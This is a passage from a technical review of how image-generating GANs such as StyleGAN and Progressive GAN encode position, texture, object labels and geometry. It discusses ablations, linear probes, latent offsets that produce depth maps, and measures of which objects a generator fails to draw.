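| Use one-cell convolutions and round filters (StyleGAN3-R) | 4.50 | 66.65 | 40.48 |

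Removing the noise inputs from an early version of the generator hardly changed EQ-T, because that version still had other sources of fixed positions. When Karras and colleagues put noise back into the finished StyleGAN3-T, EQ-T fell from 63.01 to 24.46. Ablation experiments similarly understate a unit's effect when other units do the same job.

On full-resolution faces that had not been centred or straightened, EQ-T rose from 15.89 for StyleGAN2 with starting waves to 61.69 for StyleGAN3-T. The typical pixel error fell from about 16% of the full range to about 0.08%, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. FID, a standard measure of image quality, only changed from 3.79 to 3.67, even though the way the generator places detail had changed greatly. This is expected if FID compares only still pictures. Training took 42% longer for StyleGAN3-T and 103% longer for StyleGAN3-R.

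### What the score can miss

EQ-T tests shifts of the whole picture, whereas texture sticking concerns an object that moves within it. The two are connected because a generator without access to pixel positions must place detail relative to something else, though not necessarily the object's surface. In StyleGAN3's faces, for example, the teeth still do not follow properly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect that this comes from the discriminator, which they left unchanged and which may favour front teeth at certain pixels.

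The starting waves could explain why a generator that produces such teeth can still get a high EQ-T score. The waves mark positions across the picture, so the generator can place teeth relative to the waves. Shifting the waves also shifts the teeth, so EQ-T registers no error.

Blurring can also raise the EQ-T score. StyleGAN2's training includes a term that penalises the generator when the picture changes unevenly with the latent code. This term should in principle encourage sticking, but restoring it in StyleGAN3-T raised EQ-T to 68.36 dB. It also worsened FID to 5.00, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the pictures had become slightly blurrier. The videos and the strips of hair are therefore more direct evidence than EQ-T that sticking has gone.

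### Feature maps that act as coordinates

The redesign also changed what the feature maps look like. Karras and colleagues displayed them three at a time, as the red, green and blue channels of one image. In StyleGAN2, all the maps seem to record how strong a feature is at each position, while in StyleGAN3 some seem to record phase, which is how far a repeating wave is through its cycle.

The phase of a wave can work as a coordinate. If a wave lies across a cheek and moves with it, a later layer can place a pore at a particular phase, so that the pore moves with the cheek too. Karras and colleagues argue that the network needs some such coordinate system to draw detail on a surface, but they support this only with example pictures, not measurements. A stronger test would track one point on the cheek as the pose changes and check whether the phase there stays the same.

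If the interpretation is right, dissection would probably miss these maps. A phase map alternates between high and low values across a surface, so thresholding it would produce stripes that match no object well. A low IoU would therefore be weak evidence about the map's role in drawing the object.

### How zero padding marks the edges

A 3×3 filter centred on a cell at the edge of a grid extends beyond the grid. Most generators fill the missing cells with zeros to keep the grid the same size. This zero padding also reveals where the edge is. For classifiers, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) traced much of the position information to this padding, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) confirmed this finding in a larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions*.

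Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, worked out the effect for generators. Suppose the values in a feature map have the same average m everywhere. After a convolution, the average at position i is

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i) = b + m\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}(x_k \notin \text{Pad})$$

where w<sub>k</sub> are the filter's weights, b is a constant, and the last factor is 1 for a real cell and 0 for padding. In the middle of the grid all the weights count, so every position has the same average. Near an edge some drop out.

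For example, a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1, applied to a grid of ones padded with zeros, gives 9 in the middle, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. A second pass gives 81 in the middle but 64 one step in from the corner, so the padding now affects cells that don't touch the edge. On a 4×4 grid, every cell is at most one step from an edge, so two convolutions are enough for the padding to affect all of them. On large grids, the centre gets much less information about position than the borders.

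The type of padding affects how much it reveals about position. Mirroring the cells at the edge leaves the averages unchanged but alters how neighbouring values vary together, which still reveals some position. Copying cells from the opposite edge should reveal little. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) measured how well position could be read out of a diffusion model. The error was 0.006 with zero padding and between 0.022 and 0.036 with three other kinds, including mirroring and copying from the opposite edge.

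### Generators without padding

Xu and colleagues first removed the padding, the zeros added around the border, from SinGAN, a generator that learns from a single photograph and starts from random noise that carries no position information. With padding, SinGAN trained on a picture of balloons put sky and ground in sensible places. Without it, SinGAN still drew plausible patches of balloon but scattered them with no overall arrangement. The network evidently relied on the padding to arrange the scene but not to draw the patches.

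StyleGAN2 has a second source of information about position, its learned 4×4 grid. Xu and colleagues replaced every value in that grid with the same number, so the grid no longer distinguished one place from another. The standard generator still produced similar structures along the image borders, while a version without padding filled the whole image with one colour or pattern.

For ordinary use, researchers trained new generators without padding and supplied explicit position signals, made of sine and cosine waves, either added to the first grid or used in place of it. The scores below for faces and bedrooms are on different scales. FID compares whole pictures, while the sliced Wasserstein distance compares small patches at several sizes. Lower is better for both.

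| Generator and photographs | Measure | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, with position signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | FID | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | Sliced Wasserstein | 4.1 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | Sliced Wasserstein | 19.1 | 31.2 | 17.9 |

StyleGAN2 lost little, presumably because its learned grid still supplied positions. The large losses for Progressive GAN and DCGAN are more surprising, since their first layer already has separate weights for each cell of the first grid. Position information at the coarsest level was apparently not enough, and later layers still used the padding.

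The generated images support this, as Progressive GAN did not produce well-structured faces without padding. Fine detail also suffered. Progressive GAN's patch distance rose from 3.2 to 11.2 at the finest scale, but only from 5.0 to 7.5 at the coarsest. Some of this damage could come from the slightly different resizing between layers that removing the padding requires. Adding position signals reversed about two thirds of the average increase in distance, so missing position explains most of it.

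Padding may also help explain why Bau and colleagues could add doors to buildings but not to the sky. The explanations considered so far depend on what surrounds the door. But the sky is mostly near the top in photographs of churches, and later layers can detect the top from Progressive GAN's padding. Those layers might suppress doors there whatever the surroundings. Comparing doors inserted into sky and into tall towers at the same height in the image would separate the effect of surroundings from that of position.

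Karras and colleagues treat information about absolute position as a leak, and Xu and colleagues call it indispensable, but these views are compatible. A generator of photographs needs some information about position to put the sky above the ground. StyleGAN3 provides it once, through the starting waves, and prevents later layers from recovering it in other ways. The latent code must also be able to move those waves. When Karras and colleagues fixed them in place, FID for StyleGAN3-T worsened from 4.62 to 5.93.

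### Choosing a texture and attaching it

To texture an object, a generator has to select a suitable material and fix its details to the object's surface. StyleGAN2 selects materials well, putting fur on a cat rather than on the wall behind it. Its fine layers, which come late in the network, control colour and small-scale detail. But individual hairs stay at the same pixel positions when the cat moves, so having separate layers for texture does not show that the generator first composes an object and then paints its surface.

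Texture sticking is evidence of fixed pixel patterns only in the finest detail. The head and nose do move, and sticking is not evidence against separable variables for beds or trees. But it weakens the inference from "late layers control texture" to "the generator represents surfaces", because a style scales a whole feature map and cannot specify where on the bed a stripe should go.

StyleGAN3 attaches detail to objects much better than StyleGAN2 does, but its layers still have similar roles. Karras and colleagues trained it without mixing latent codes, then combined two codes in one picture. Head pose, face shape, hair length and glasses came mostly from the code in the coarse layers, while colouring and finer features came mostly from the code in the fine layers. Obviously broken pictures were rare, so the layers' roles do not depend on mixing codes during training. However, the control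 was less clean, and some features, such as how feminine a face looked, did not reliably come from one code.

StyleGAN3 places texture better than StyleGAN2, but it does not make all attributes easier to separate. Alaluf and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' measurements on a StyleGAN3 trained on aligned faces. Compared with StyleGAN2, disentanglement (0.47) and completeness (0.43) were both lower for w. For single style channels, disentanglement was higher (0.89) but completeness was lower (0.76).

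Most of this evidence comes from faces and animals. Beaches are the only scenes among StyleGAN3's six test sets. On these, StyleGAN3 produced apparent camera movement, while StyleGAN2 faded details in. StyleGAN3 also seemed to draw a smaller range of scene layouts properly. Karras and colleagues suspect that without noise inputs, the network spends capacity on producing randomness. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pattern on a bedspread moves with the bed in a bedroom generator.

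Not all later GANs have kept the remedy. *StyleGAN-T* (2023), which generates pictures from written prompts, returned to StyleGAN2's layers and noise inputs. The paper cites the extra computation equivariance requires, the demands it makes on training data, and the success of other image generators without it. Newer GANs, such as the one in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025), use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) lists attention, resampling and nonlinear steps among the operations that break equivariance, and *UNet-AF* (2026) still adds filters around resampling and nonlinear steps in a convolutional network. A recent generator may therefore draw better fur than StyleGAN3, but the fur may follow the animal's movement less closely.

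## Reading object labels and geometry out of the generator

Decoding experiments read information from the generator without changing it, whereas the experiments described so far alter the generator or its latent code and then examine the picture. A researcher records the generator's internal values while it generates an image of a bedroom, then trains a probe to predict from those values which pixels show a bed or how far away each wall is. The values must contain this information, so the important question is how simple a probe can be and still recover it.

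### One matrix for every pixel

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used about the simplest probe there is. They take the feature maps of every layer except the last, enlarge them all to the size of the picture and stack them, so that each pixel has a list of numbers with one entry from every channel. A single matrix T turns this list into a score for each label:

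$$S_{ij} = T\,X_{ij}$$

Here X<sub>ij</sub> is the list of channel values at pixel (i, j), and S<sub>ij</sub> contains the scores. The pixel gets the label with the highest score. Suppose a pixel has only two channels, with values 3 and 1. If the row of T for "bed" is (2, −1) and the row for "wall" is (0, 2), the scores are 5 and 2, so the pixel is labeled bed. Every pixel uses the same matrix T, and each row of T is a direction in the space of channel values.

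Xu and Zheng trained T to reproduce a segmenter's labels for 51,200 generated pictures, so nobody had to outline objects by hand. They then tested T on another 10,000 pictures. The segmenter for faces distinguishes 15 regions, such as hair and nose. For bedrooms and churches, they used a subset of the 150 classes that a general segmenter recognizes.

They also trained two nonlinear probes on the same feature maps. The better one passes each layer's maps through three convolutions with nonlinear steps in between, then sums the results. The table gives the mean IoU in percent, first for the linear probe and then for this nonlinear probe.

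| Generator | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 65.5 / 66.5 | 33.2 / 34.3 | 51.3 / 53.0 |
| StyleGAN | 69.1 / 70.5 | 39.9 / 43.3 | 35.4 / 37.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7 / 81.0 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 37.7 / 38.7 |

The nonlinear probe always outperforms the linear one, but by at most 3.4 points, even though its filters can also use neighbouring pixels. Xu and Zheng conclude that a well-trained GAN encodes the labels linearly.

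### What the scores leave out

A perfect score is possible here, because running the rest of the generator and then the segmenter would reproduce every label. The scores of 53.9 for bedrooms and 37.7 for churches are modest by comparison, and rare classes probably account for much of the shortfall. The small gap between the two probes shows only that a little nonlinearity barely improves the score. The labels that neither probe can extract may not be encoded linearly.

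The high score for faces is hard to interpret without a baseline. Portraits in these datasets are aligned, so the eyes fall on nearly the same pixels in every picture, and a fixed map that gave each pixel its most common label would already score fairly well. Only the difference between that map's score and 79.7 would depend on the generator's values for the particular face. The main text of the paper doesn't report this comparison.

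Because the probe reads all the layers stacked together, it also can't show where in the network the label becomes available. It could combine a coarse layer's signal for a large object in the lower middle with a fine layer's signal for patterned cloth and correctly predict "bed", even though no single layer had both pieces of information in usable form. The obvious next step would be to fit a separate matrix for each layer. If a matrix on the 8×8 grid could distinguish beds from sofas, that would be evidence that the generator has a plan for the room well before it produces the pixels.

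A smaller problem is that only the differences between rows of T have a definite meaning, so the "bed" row is not a bed direction on its own. Adding the same list of numbers to every row changes all the scores at a pixel by the same amount and leaves every label unchanged.

### Flat boundaries without tight clusters

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, largely removed this last difficulty. They trained a separate yes-or-no boundary for each label, so the boundary for beds, for example, must separate beds from everything else without reference to the other rows. For StyleGAN2, the mean IoU was only slightly lower than with a joint matrix on the same features: 81.7 versus 82.7 for faces, 43.5 versus 45.2 for bedrooms, and 33.7 versus 35.2 for churches. The original StyleGAN had a larger drop on bedrooms, from 37.3 to 30.9.

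To save memory, they used only the finest grids, with one layer from each. For StyleGAN2 bedrooms this meant 896 channels on grids from 64×64 to 256×256. In Progressive GAN, single channels on grids this fine mostly match materials, edges and colours. A weighted sum of such channels can evidently still separate many objects, which would be expected if object information were spread over many channels at this stage. But the sum may be separating beds by their fabric and their place in the picture, and a generator working only in pixel patterns would have those cues too.

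The 2022 results also qualify the geometric picture in the earlier paper. Xu and Zheng had averaged the feature lists of each class over 3,000 generated faces and given each pixel the label of the nearest average. The resulting masks looked reasonable, which they took as further evidence for a linear code. Xu and colleagues measured the same procedure and found that it did far worse than a trained matrix, scoring 49.6 against 82.7 for StyleGAN2 faces and 41.8 against 69.3 for Progressive GAN faces. The feature lists for hair apparently spread out, perhaps along directions for colour and lighting, instead of gathering around one typical value, but a flat boundary can still separate them from skin.

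They used this property to find parts without any labels. Their algorithm divides the pixels of 256 generated pictures into many small clusters, finds the cluster that is hardest to separate with a flat boundary, and merges it with the one it is most easily confused with. It repeats this until few clusters remain. With 26 clusters on StyleGAN2 faces, the best match between clusters and named regions had a mean IoU of 56.3, compared with 52.6 for k-means clustering. On Progressive GAN faces, the scores were 29.0 and 17.4. The features therefore partly separate eyes, lips and hair without labels, though only weakly in the older generator.

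### Labels from a handful of pictures

If the generator encodes objects in a simple way, a probe should need few examples to learn the encoding. Xu and Zheng tested this by retraining the probe for StyleGAN2 on very small samples, five times for each sample size, and averaging the mean IoU across the five runs.

| Labelled pictures | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
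| 4 | 64.8 | 36.5 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 68.4 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| 16 | 70.2 | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

Sixteen labelled pictures are enough to reach 88% of the full score on faces, 78% on bedrooms and 73% on churches. This is less surprising given that a single 256×256 picture of a bedroom supplies 65,536 labelled pixels. But neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and one bedroom may have no lamp, which would help explain why the score rises steeply from one picture to four.

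Other groups found much the same with somewhat larger probes. In *Learning High-Resolution Domain-Specific Representations with a GAN Generator*, Galeev, Sofiiuk and colleagues (2020) separated hair from background with a light convolutional decoder. One labelled picture was enough to produce usable masks, and using more than ten improved them little. In *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021) also trained a probe on a single labelled example, and they described the generator's features as "readily discriminative".

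The best-known application is producing training data. For *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) had one annotator outline objects and parts in 16 to 40 generated pictures per category. Their StyleGAN gives each pixel a list of 5,056 numbers, from which ten small three-layer networks, trained on the annotated pictures, predict its label by majority vote. The researchers generated 10,000 labelled pictures, discarded the 10% on which the networks disagreed most, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest.

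On 20 real bedroom photographs with 19 classes, that segmenter reached a mean IoU of 36.8. A method that combined the 40 labelled pictures with unlabelled photographs reached 30.2, and fine-tuning a network trained on another dataset reached 22.5. The decoded labels were therefore good enough to train another network, and the training carried over to real rooms. The score is weaker evidence about how the generator stores the labels, because the probe is nonlinear and is never given a photograph.

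A similar approach works for some geometry. Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *LARGE*, start from a flat boundary in StyleGAN's latent space that separates faces turned left from faces turned right. The distance of a code w from this boundary is

$$d = w \cdot n + b$$

where n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and b is a constant. The yes-or-no labels used to find the boundary contain no angles. Yet on generated faces the distance is almost proportional to how far the head is turned, and a straight line explains 92% of the variation. Two faces with known angles are then enough to convert distances into degrees.

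Nitzan and colleagues also compared the GAN's latent space with other representations, which most of these studies did not do. They fitted the same kind of boundary to the raw pixels, to 30 summary components of the pixels and to the features of two other trained networks, then predicted head angle from distance to the boundary. The GAN's latent space gave the most accurate predictions, so the regularity is a property of that space rather than of faces in general. However, head angle describes one object in a standard pose and is much simpler than the layout of a room.

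### Turning a bedroom into its depth map

A probe adds something to the generator, if only a matrix, and one can always ask whether the addition did the work. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, avoided probes and used the generator's own layers to draw the answer. They looked for a fixed change to the latent code that makes a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms produce a depth map of the room it would otherwise have drawn:

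$$d_c = \arg\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\big|\,G(w+d) - P_c(G(w))\,\big|$$

G(w) is the ordinary picture, and P<sub>c</sub> is an existing network that estimates property c, such as depth, from a picture. The search finds the offset d that brings G(w + d) closest, on average over many rooms, to that estimate. The code w has a separate vector for each layer, so for a 14-layer generator the search chooses 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers for d. The generator's weights don't change. Each search used about 2,000 rooms, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes.

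The same offset works for every room. Bhattad and colleagues found offsets for depth, for surface normals (the direction each surface faces), for albedo (a surface's own colour without the effect of light) and for shading. They also found offsets for segmentation maps, one kind of object at a time. Because the offset d never changes, each room's particular arrangement has to come from w.

Measured against the output of the segmenter that guided the search, the generator's maps had a mean IoU of 90.4 for beds, 87.1 for windows, 84.0 for paintings, 76.6 for pillows and 71.9 for lamps, an average of 82.0. DPT, a large segmentation network, scored 87.7 against the same reference. In some pictures the offset marked lamps that the reference segmenter had missed, so part of the disagreement comes from errors in the reference.

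This result is more constrained than a good probe score. The values that normally produce a photograph of a bed can produce a clean silhouette of it when a fixed offset changes the styles, with no new layer to compute where the bed is. That would be hard to explain if the generator had only local patches of colour and grain. But it doesn't show that the generator makes a depth map or a bed mask while producing an ordinary picture. The offset changes the styles of all the layers at once, and the silhouette may exist only under those changed styles.

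### The same network for fitting and scoring

StyleGAN had a lower average depth error (0.102) than four networks trained to estimate geometry (0.124 to 0.139), but the errors were measured against the output of ZoeDepth, another depth network, because the generated rooms have no true depths. ZoeDepth had also supplied the targets for the search, so the offset, unlike the four networks, could reproduce ZoeDepth's tendencies, including its mistakes and its way of scaling distances. The comparison therefore shows that the offset imitates ZoeDepth well, but not that it estimates depth better than the other networks.

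StyleGAN had the same advantage on surface normals, because one network, Omnidata-v2, provided both the targets and the reference. It still did worse than the competitors, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050. Its normal maps look plausible but less sharp.

Both comparisons lack a simple baseline, which would be to predict the same average depth map for every room. This map would have a moderate error, because most bedroom pictures show near things at the bottom and far things in the middle. The amount by which 0.102 is lower than that error would show how much the offset captures about the individual room.

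Two further checks don't depend on the reference in the same way. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, but the two resulting maps should still multiply to give the original picture. In their examples, the product matched the picture more closely than it did with the reference method's maps. They also used an existing StyleGAN technique to relight 214 rooms in 16 ways, and compared the normals. These should stay the same, because lighting doesn't change the direction a surface faces. Normals from dedicated networks changed by about 8 degrees on average, and the generator's changed much less. However, the generator's normals were also blurrier, and a map with little detail can easily be stable.

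Bhattad and colleagues tested whether offsets can make StyleGAN perform arbitrary image operations by searching for one that swaps the left and right halves of the picture. They found none, which rules out an all-purpose image processor. But the architecture probably made the task impossible, because styles act on whole feature maps and changing them could not easily move a bed across the room. Producing a depth map requires no such movement, since every outline stays in place.

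A more demanding control would use a map that keeps the object outlines but has no physical meaning. Researchers could give each kind of object an arbitrary shade of grey, with beds and ceilings dark and lamps and walls light, and search for an offset that produces this map. If the search worked as well for arbitrary greys as for depth, the generator would have usable outlines of objects but would be no better suited to representing distance than arbitrary shades.

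### Small changes to the weights

Bhattad and colleagues suspected that other generators would behave the same way. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, tested this with a method that does not need StyleGAN's latent space. They freeze the generator and add a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

$$o = Wa + W_u W_l\,a$$

W is the original matrix, a is its input and o is its output. W<sub>l</sub> compresses the input to eight numbers and W<sub>u</sub> expands them again, so the correction has few weights to train. This method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Du and colleagues apply it to the StyleGAN matrices that compute styles from w. An offset adds the same amount to the styles of every picture, while LoRA can add a different amount for each one. In their comparison on 500 generated pictures, LoRA recovered normals much more accurately than the offsets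 had.

The table gives the average error of the surface normals and the share of pixels whose depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference. VQGAN builds a picture from a sequence of learned codes, and Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model.

| Generator | Training pictures | Error of normals | Depth close to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 20.0° | 62% |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.9° | 91% |
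| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.3° | 94% |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.9° | 67% |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.1° | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | Many kinds | 16.6° | 53% |

The exception is StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet. Its normals and depth showed only rough shapes, and albedo and shading failed altogether. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of its images. ImageNet's variety may also contribute, because a single small correction has to work for a thousand classes, whereas all bedrooms have a floor, a back wall and a bed.

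They also argue that better generators contain better geometry. Among the three face generators, the error for normals falls with the Fréchet inception distance, which is 9.6 for VQGAN, 3.6 for StyleGAN2 and 2.2 for StyleGAN-XL. But this compares only three models, each with a different design, and the error for shading rises slightly as the distance falls.

Scoring on generated pictures is circular, as before, because the same networks supply the training targets and score the results. Diffusion models can be tested without this circularity because they can take a real photograph as input. On photographs with known geometry, the adapted Stable Diffusion had a median error of 12.5 degrees for surface normals, slightly better than the 13.4 degrees of the network that had produced its training targets, though its mean error was worse (20.3 against 18.9 degrees). DINOv2, a recognition network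 that doesn't generate images, did about as well after a similar adaptation. Geometry that a small correction can extract is therefore common in large vision networks and is not evidence of a special procedure for composing scenes.

### Controls for a probe

A probe is trained on labels, so it can learn to compute a property from simpler information in the network's values, even if the network doesn't compute that property. Larger probes are more likely to do this, but even a single matrix can compute a lot from several thousand inputs. One standard check is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose values contain no learned structure. Another is a control task, in which the probe learns to predict arbitrary labels from the trained network's values. If it predicts these nearly as well as the real labels, its success with the real labels comes more from its own flexibility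 than from the network.

| Study | What it decoded | Controls and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zheng | Object and part labels | Two nonlinear probes |
| Xu and colleagues | Object and part labels | Class averages, other clustering methods |
| Nitzan and colleagues | Head angle, age | Pixels and the features of other networks |
| Bhattad and colleagues | Depth, normals, albedo, shading, masks | An offset that swaps the halves |
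| Du and colleagues | Depth, normals, albedo, shading | An untrained network, for Stable Diffusion only |

Du and colleagues found that an untrained Stable Diffusion network gave poor normals after the same adaptation, so the adaptation alone could not explain the trained network's results. They could run this check because the network takes a picture as input, and an untrained copy can be given the same picture of a bedroom. The check would not work on a GAN, because an untrained generator does not produce a picture of a bedroom.

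A workable substitute would be to feed the generated images to an untrained convolutional network, stack its feature maps as Xu and Zheng did, and train the same kind of matrix on them. Random filters respond to colour, edges and position, but they haven't been trained to recognise objects such as beds. StyleGAN2's 53.9 on bedrooms would be much less impressive if the matrix reached 40 with these features than if it reached 15.

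Passing such checks would still not show that the later layers use the information. A decodable property also may not vary in any useful way, as with the "railroad" boundary for bedrooms. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how generators use the geometry that LoRA recovers.

### A viewing direction that does not turn the view

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, November 2026) shows how much decoding a property can differ from controlling it. Ding looked for the camera's viewing direction in eight frozen vision models, none of them GANs. Four are diffusion models (PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, DiT-XL/2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5) and four are recognition networks (DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP).

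Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. The camera moved around them, but each picture was framed so that the centres of the spheres stayed on the same two pixels. A probe could therefore not read the direction α from the spheres' positions and had to rely on perspective, shading and shadows. In all eight models, a single plane in the space of internal values followed the direction across scenes:

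$$\tilde{h}(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{bmatrix}$$

Here h̃ is the difference between the values at the two spheres, minus its average over the camera path, and W is a matrix shared by all scenes. In PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, the plane explained 71% of the variation in new scenes at the sixth block of layers, and none of it with shuffled labels.

On camera paths like those used for training, a linear probe on PixArt-α predicted the direction with an average error of 4.6 degrees. Another baseline, a small network that saw only measurements of the spheres and their shadows, had an error of 3.6 degrees. By the usual standard, the probe had shown nothing that a few measurements of the picture could not supply. The probe did better only at camera positions far from any in the training set, where its error was 6.5 degrees and the small network's was 63. Probes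 on seven of the eight models held up about as well there. None of the GAN studies in the table tested its probe this way, for instance by training it on rooms seen from the left and testing it on rooms seen from the right.

Ding then edited the plane in PixArt-α. Removing it at the sixth block raised the error of direction probes at the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing a different part of the values, with at least as much variation, raised the error to only 9 degrees. So later blocks get much of their information about direction from this plane, and it was reasonable to expect the plane to control the view.

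Ding set the plane to a direction 90 or 180 degrees away while the model regenerated a scene. In the eight scenes that the model could reproduce faithfully without edits, the view turned by 7 degrees at most, although the material of the spheres, the shadows and the floor texture changed. A second method, which nudged the whole picture until the probe's output matched the desired direction, mainly recoloured the spheres. Ding's explanation is that the probe reads the direction at the spheres, which take up 5% of the picture, while the perspective depends on evidence spread over the floor and background.

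A GAN might respond differently. Changing the code in StyleGAN's first two layers moves the corner of a room, so it has a working control for the viewpoint. But that control acts on entire feature maps, whereas Ding's edit to the plane changed only the patches around the spheres. The directions found with Xu and Zheng's matrix are also local, because they apply to one pixel at a time.

The matching experiment for a GAN would remove the direction for "bed" from one layer's values wherever the bed stands, then run the remaining layers. As controls, it would separately remove a random direction and a direction along which the values vary as much as they do along the "bed" direction. If the bed disappeared only when the "bed" direction was removed, and floor and wall filled the space, the later layers would be using the direction the probe had found.

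## What the finished images show

Researchers can find evidence of what a generator learned without examining its internal values. They can count the objects in its finished pictures, check the shadows and perspective, or ask people whether a room looks real. Unlike ablation, these tests don't alter the network. However, generators that work in very different ways can produce the same picture, so the pictures are indirect evidence of how a generator works.

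### Comparing the areas of objects

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 photographs of the same type of scene. They ran Xiao and colleagues' segmenter on both sets and measured how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered in every picture. If curtains fill 3% of the average bedroom photograph but only 1% of the average generated bedroom, the generator produces too few curtains or makes them too small.

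To summarise all the classes in one number, they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD):

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ<sub>g</sub> and μ<sub>t</sub> are the mean areas of each class in the generated and training pictures. The covariance matrices Σ<sub>g</sub> and Σ<sub>t</sub> describe how much each area varies and which classes tend to appear together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) has the same form but compares a classifier's features instead of object areas.

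With a single class, the formula reduces to (μ<sub>g</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>)² + (σ<sub>g</sub> − σ<sub>t</sub>)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the means are 10 and 8 and the standard deviations are 5 and 3, the distance is 4 + 4 = 8. A generator that put exactly the average amount of bed in every room would still get a poor score, because its standard deviation would be zero.

| Bedroom pictures compared with photographs | FSD | Objects the generator draws too little of |
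|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| A second sample of photographs | 5.57 | – |

Two random samples of real photographs differ by 5.57, so StyleGAN's distance is only about four times the sampling noise. But large objects dominate this distance because it squares differences in area. A shortfall in beds of 2% of the picture's area adds 100 times as much to the first term as a shortfall in lamps of 0.2%. The class-by-class comparison is more informative about small objects.

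FSD also doesn't measure where objects are. A generator that placed every bed on the ceiling could get a perfect score if the segmenter still recognised the beds, and so could one that had memorised its training photographs. So a low FSD is not evidence that a generator has separate variables for objects.

### People missing from churches

Progressive GANs trained on other scenes also underproduce particular objects. Bau and colleagues found too few people, cars and fences in generated churches, too few chairs and stove exhausts in kitchens, and too few coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms. Rarity alone does not explain this, since the church generator underproduces people more than fountains even though people are more common in the church photographs.

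The same design can learn to draw people when trained on other photographs. In the 2018 ablation experiments, the conference-room generator drew people, and switching off 20 units removed most of the people from its images. Perhaps people are easier to learn in conference rooms, where they sit in similar positions around a table.

The counts cannot show whether the church generator leaves people out or draws them so badly that the segmenter misses them. Finding out requires a picture in which a person should appear.

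### Reconstructing a photograph

Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contain people and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. The obvious method, searching for a latent code z, failed with the 15-layer Progressive GAN even for pictures the generator had made itself, so a person missing from the result might only mean that the search had failed.

They therefore solved an easier problem, which they call layer inversion. They split the generator into a few early layers and the remaining layers G<sub>f</sub>, and searched for the feature maps r that the later layers receive:

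$$x' = G_f(r^{*}), \qquad r^{*} = \arg\min_r \; \ell\big(G_f(r),\, x\big)$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the reconstruction, and ℓ measures how much two pictures differ in their pixels and in the features of a recognition network. The later layers can produce any picture the whole generator can, because they can be given any r that the early layers output. So if no r makes the later layers produce a particular photograph, no z can make the whole generator produce it.

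The search needs a good starting point. Bau and colleagues train a small network to undo each layer, join these networks into an encoder, and use it to estimate z from the photograph. They then run this estimate through the early layers, add a small correction δ<sub>i</sub> after each one, and adjust the corrections to minimise

$$\ell\big(x,\, G_f(r)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

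The second term keeps r close to values that the early layers could plausibly produce. Reconstructions of 100 generated pictures were more than 99% accurate, measured by their correlation with the originals.

With real photographs, the method often lost whole objects. Large human figures disappeared from the church pictures, as did the parallel lines of a fence. The generator continued the scene where the people had been, rather than drawing blurred figures. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

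The tablecloth resembles the edits in which Yang and colleagues turned sofas into beds, where a large object stayed in place but became a different kind of object. It could also have come from a generator that works in pixel patterns, since white cloth in the middle of a bedroom photograph usually belongs to a bed.

Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator cannot draw the missing objects. The high accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they measured it on pictures that the generator can draw, and the solutions for those pictures are probably close to the encoder's estimates. The encoder learned from generated pictures, which contain few people, and the penalty discourages the search from moving far from the encoder's estimate. The search may therefore have missed some people that the generator can draw. Repeating the search from many starting points with a weaker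 penalty would help to check this.

### Why leaving people out costs little

A generator that cannot draw people might still have separate variables for trees and doors. The training objective does little to penalize it for failing to learn a difficult class.

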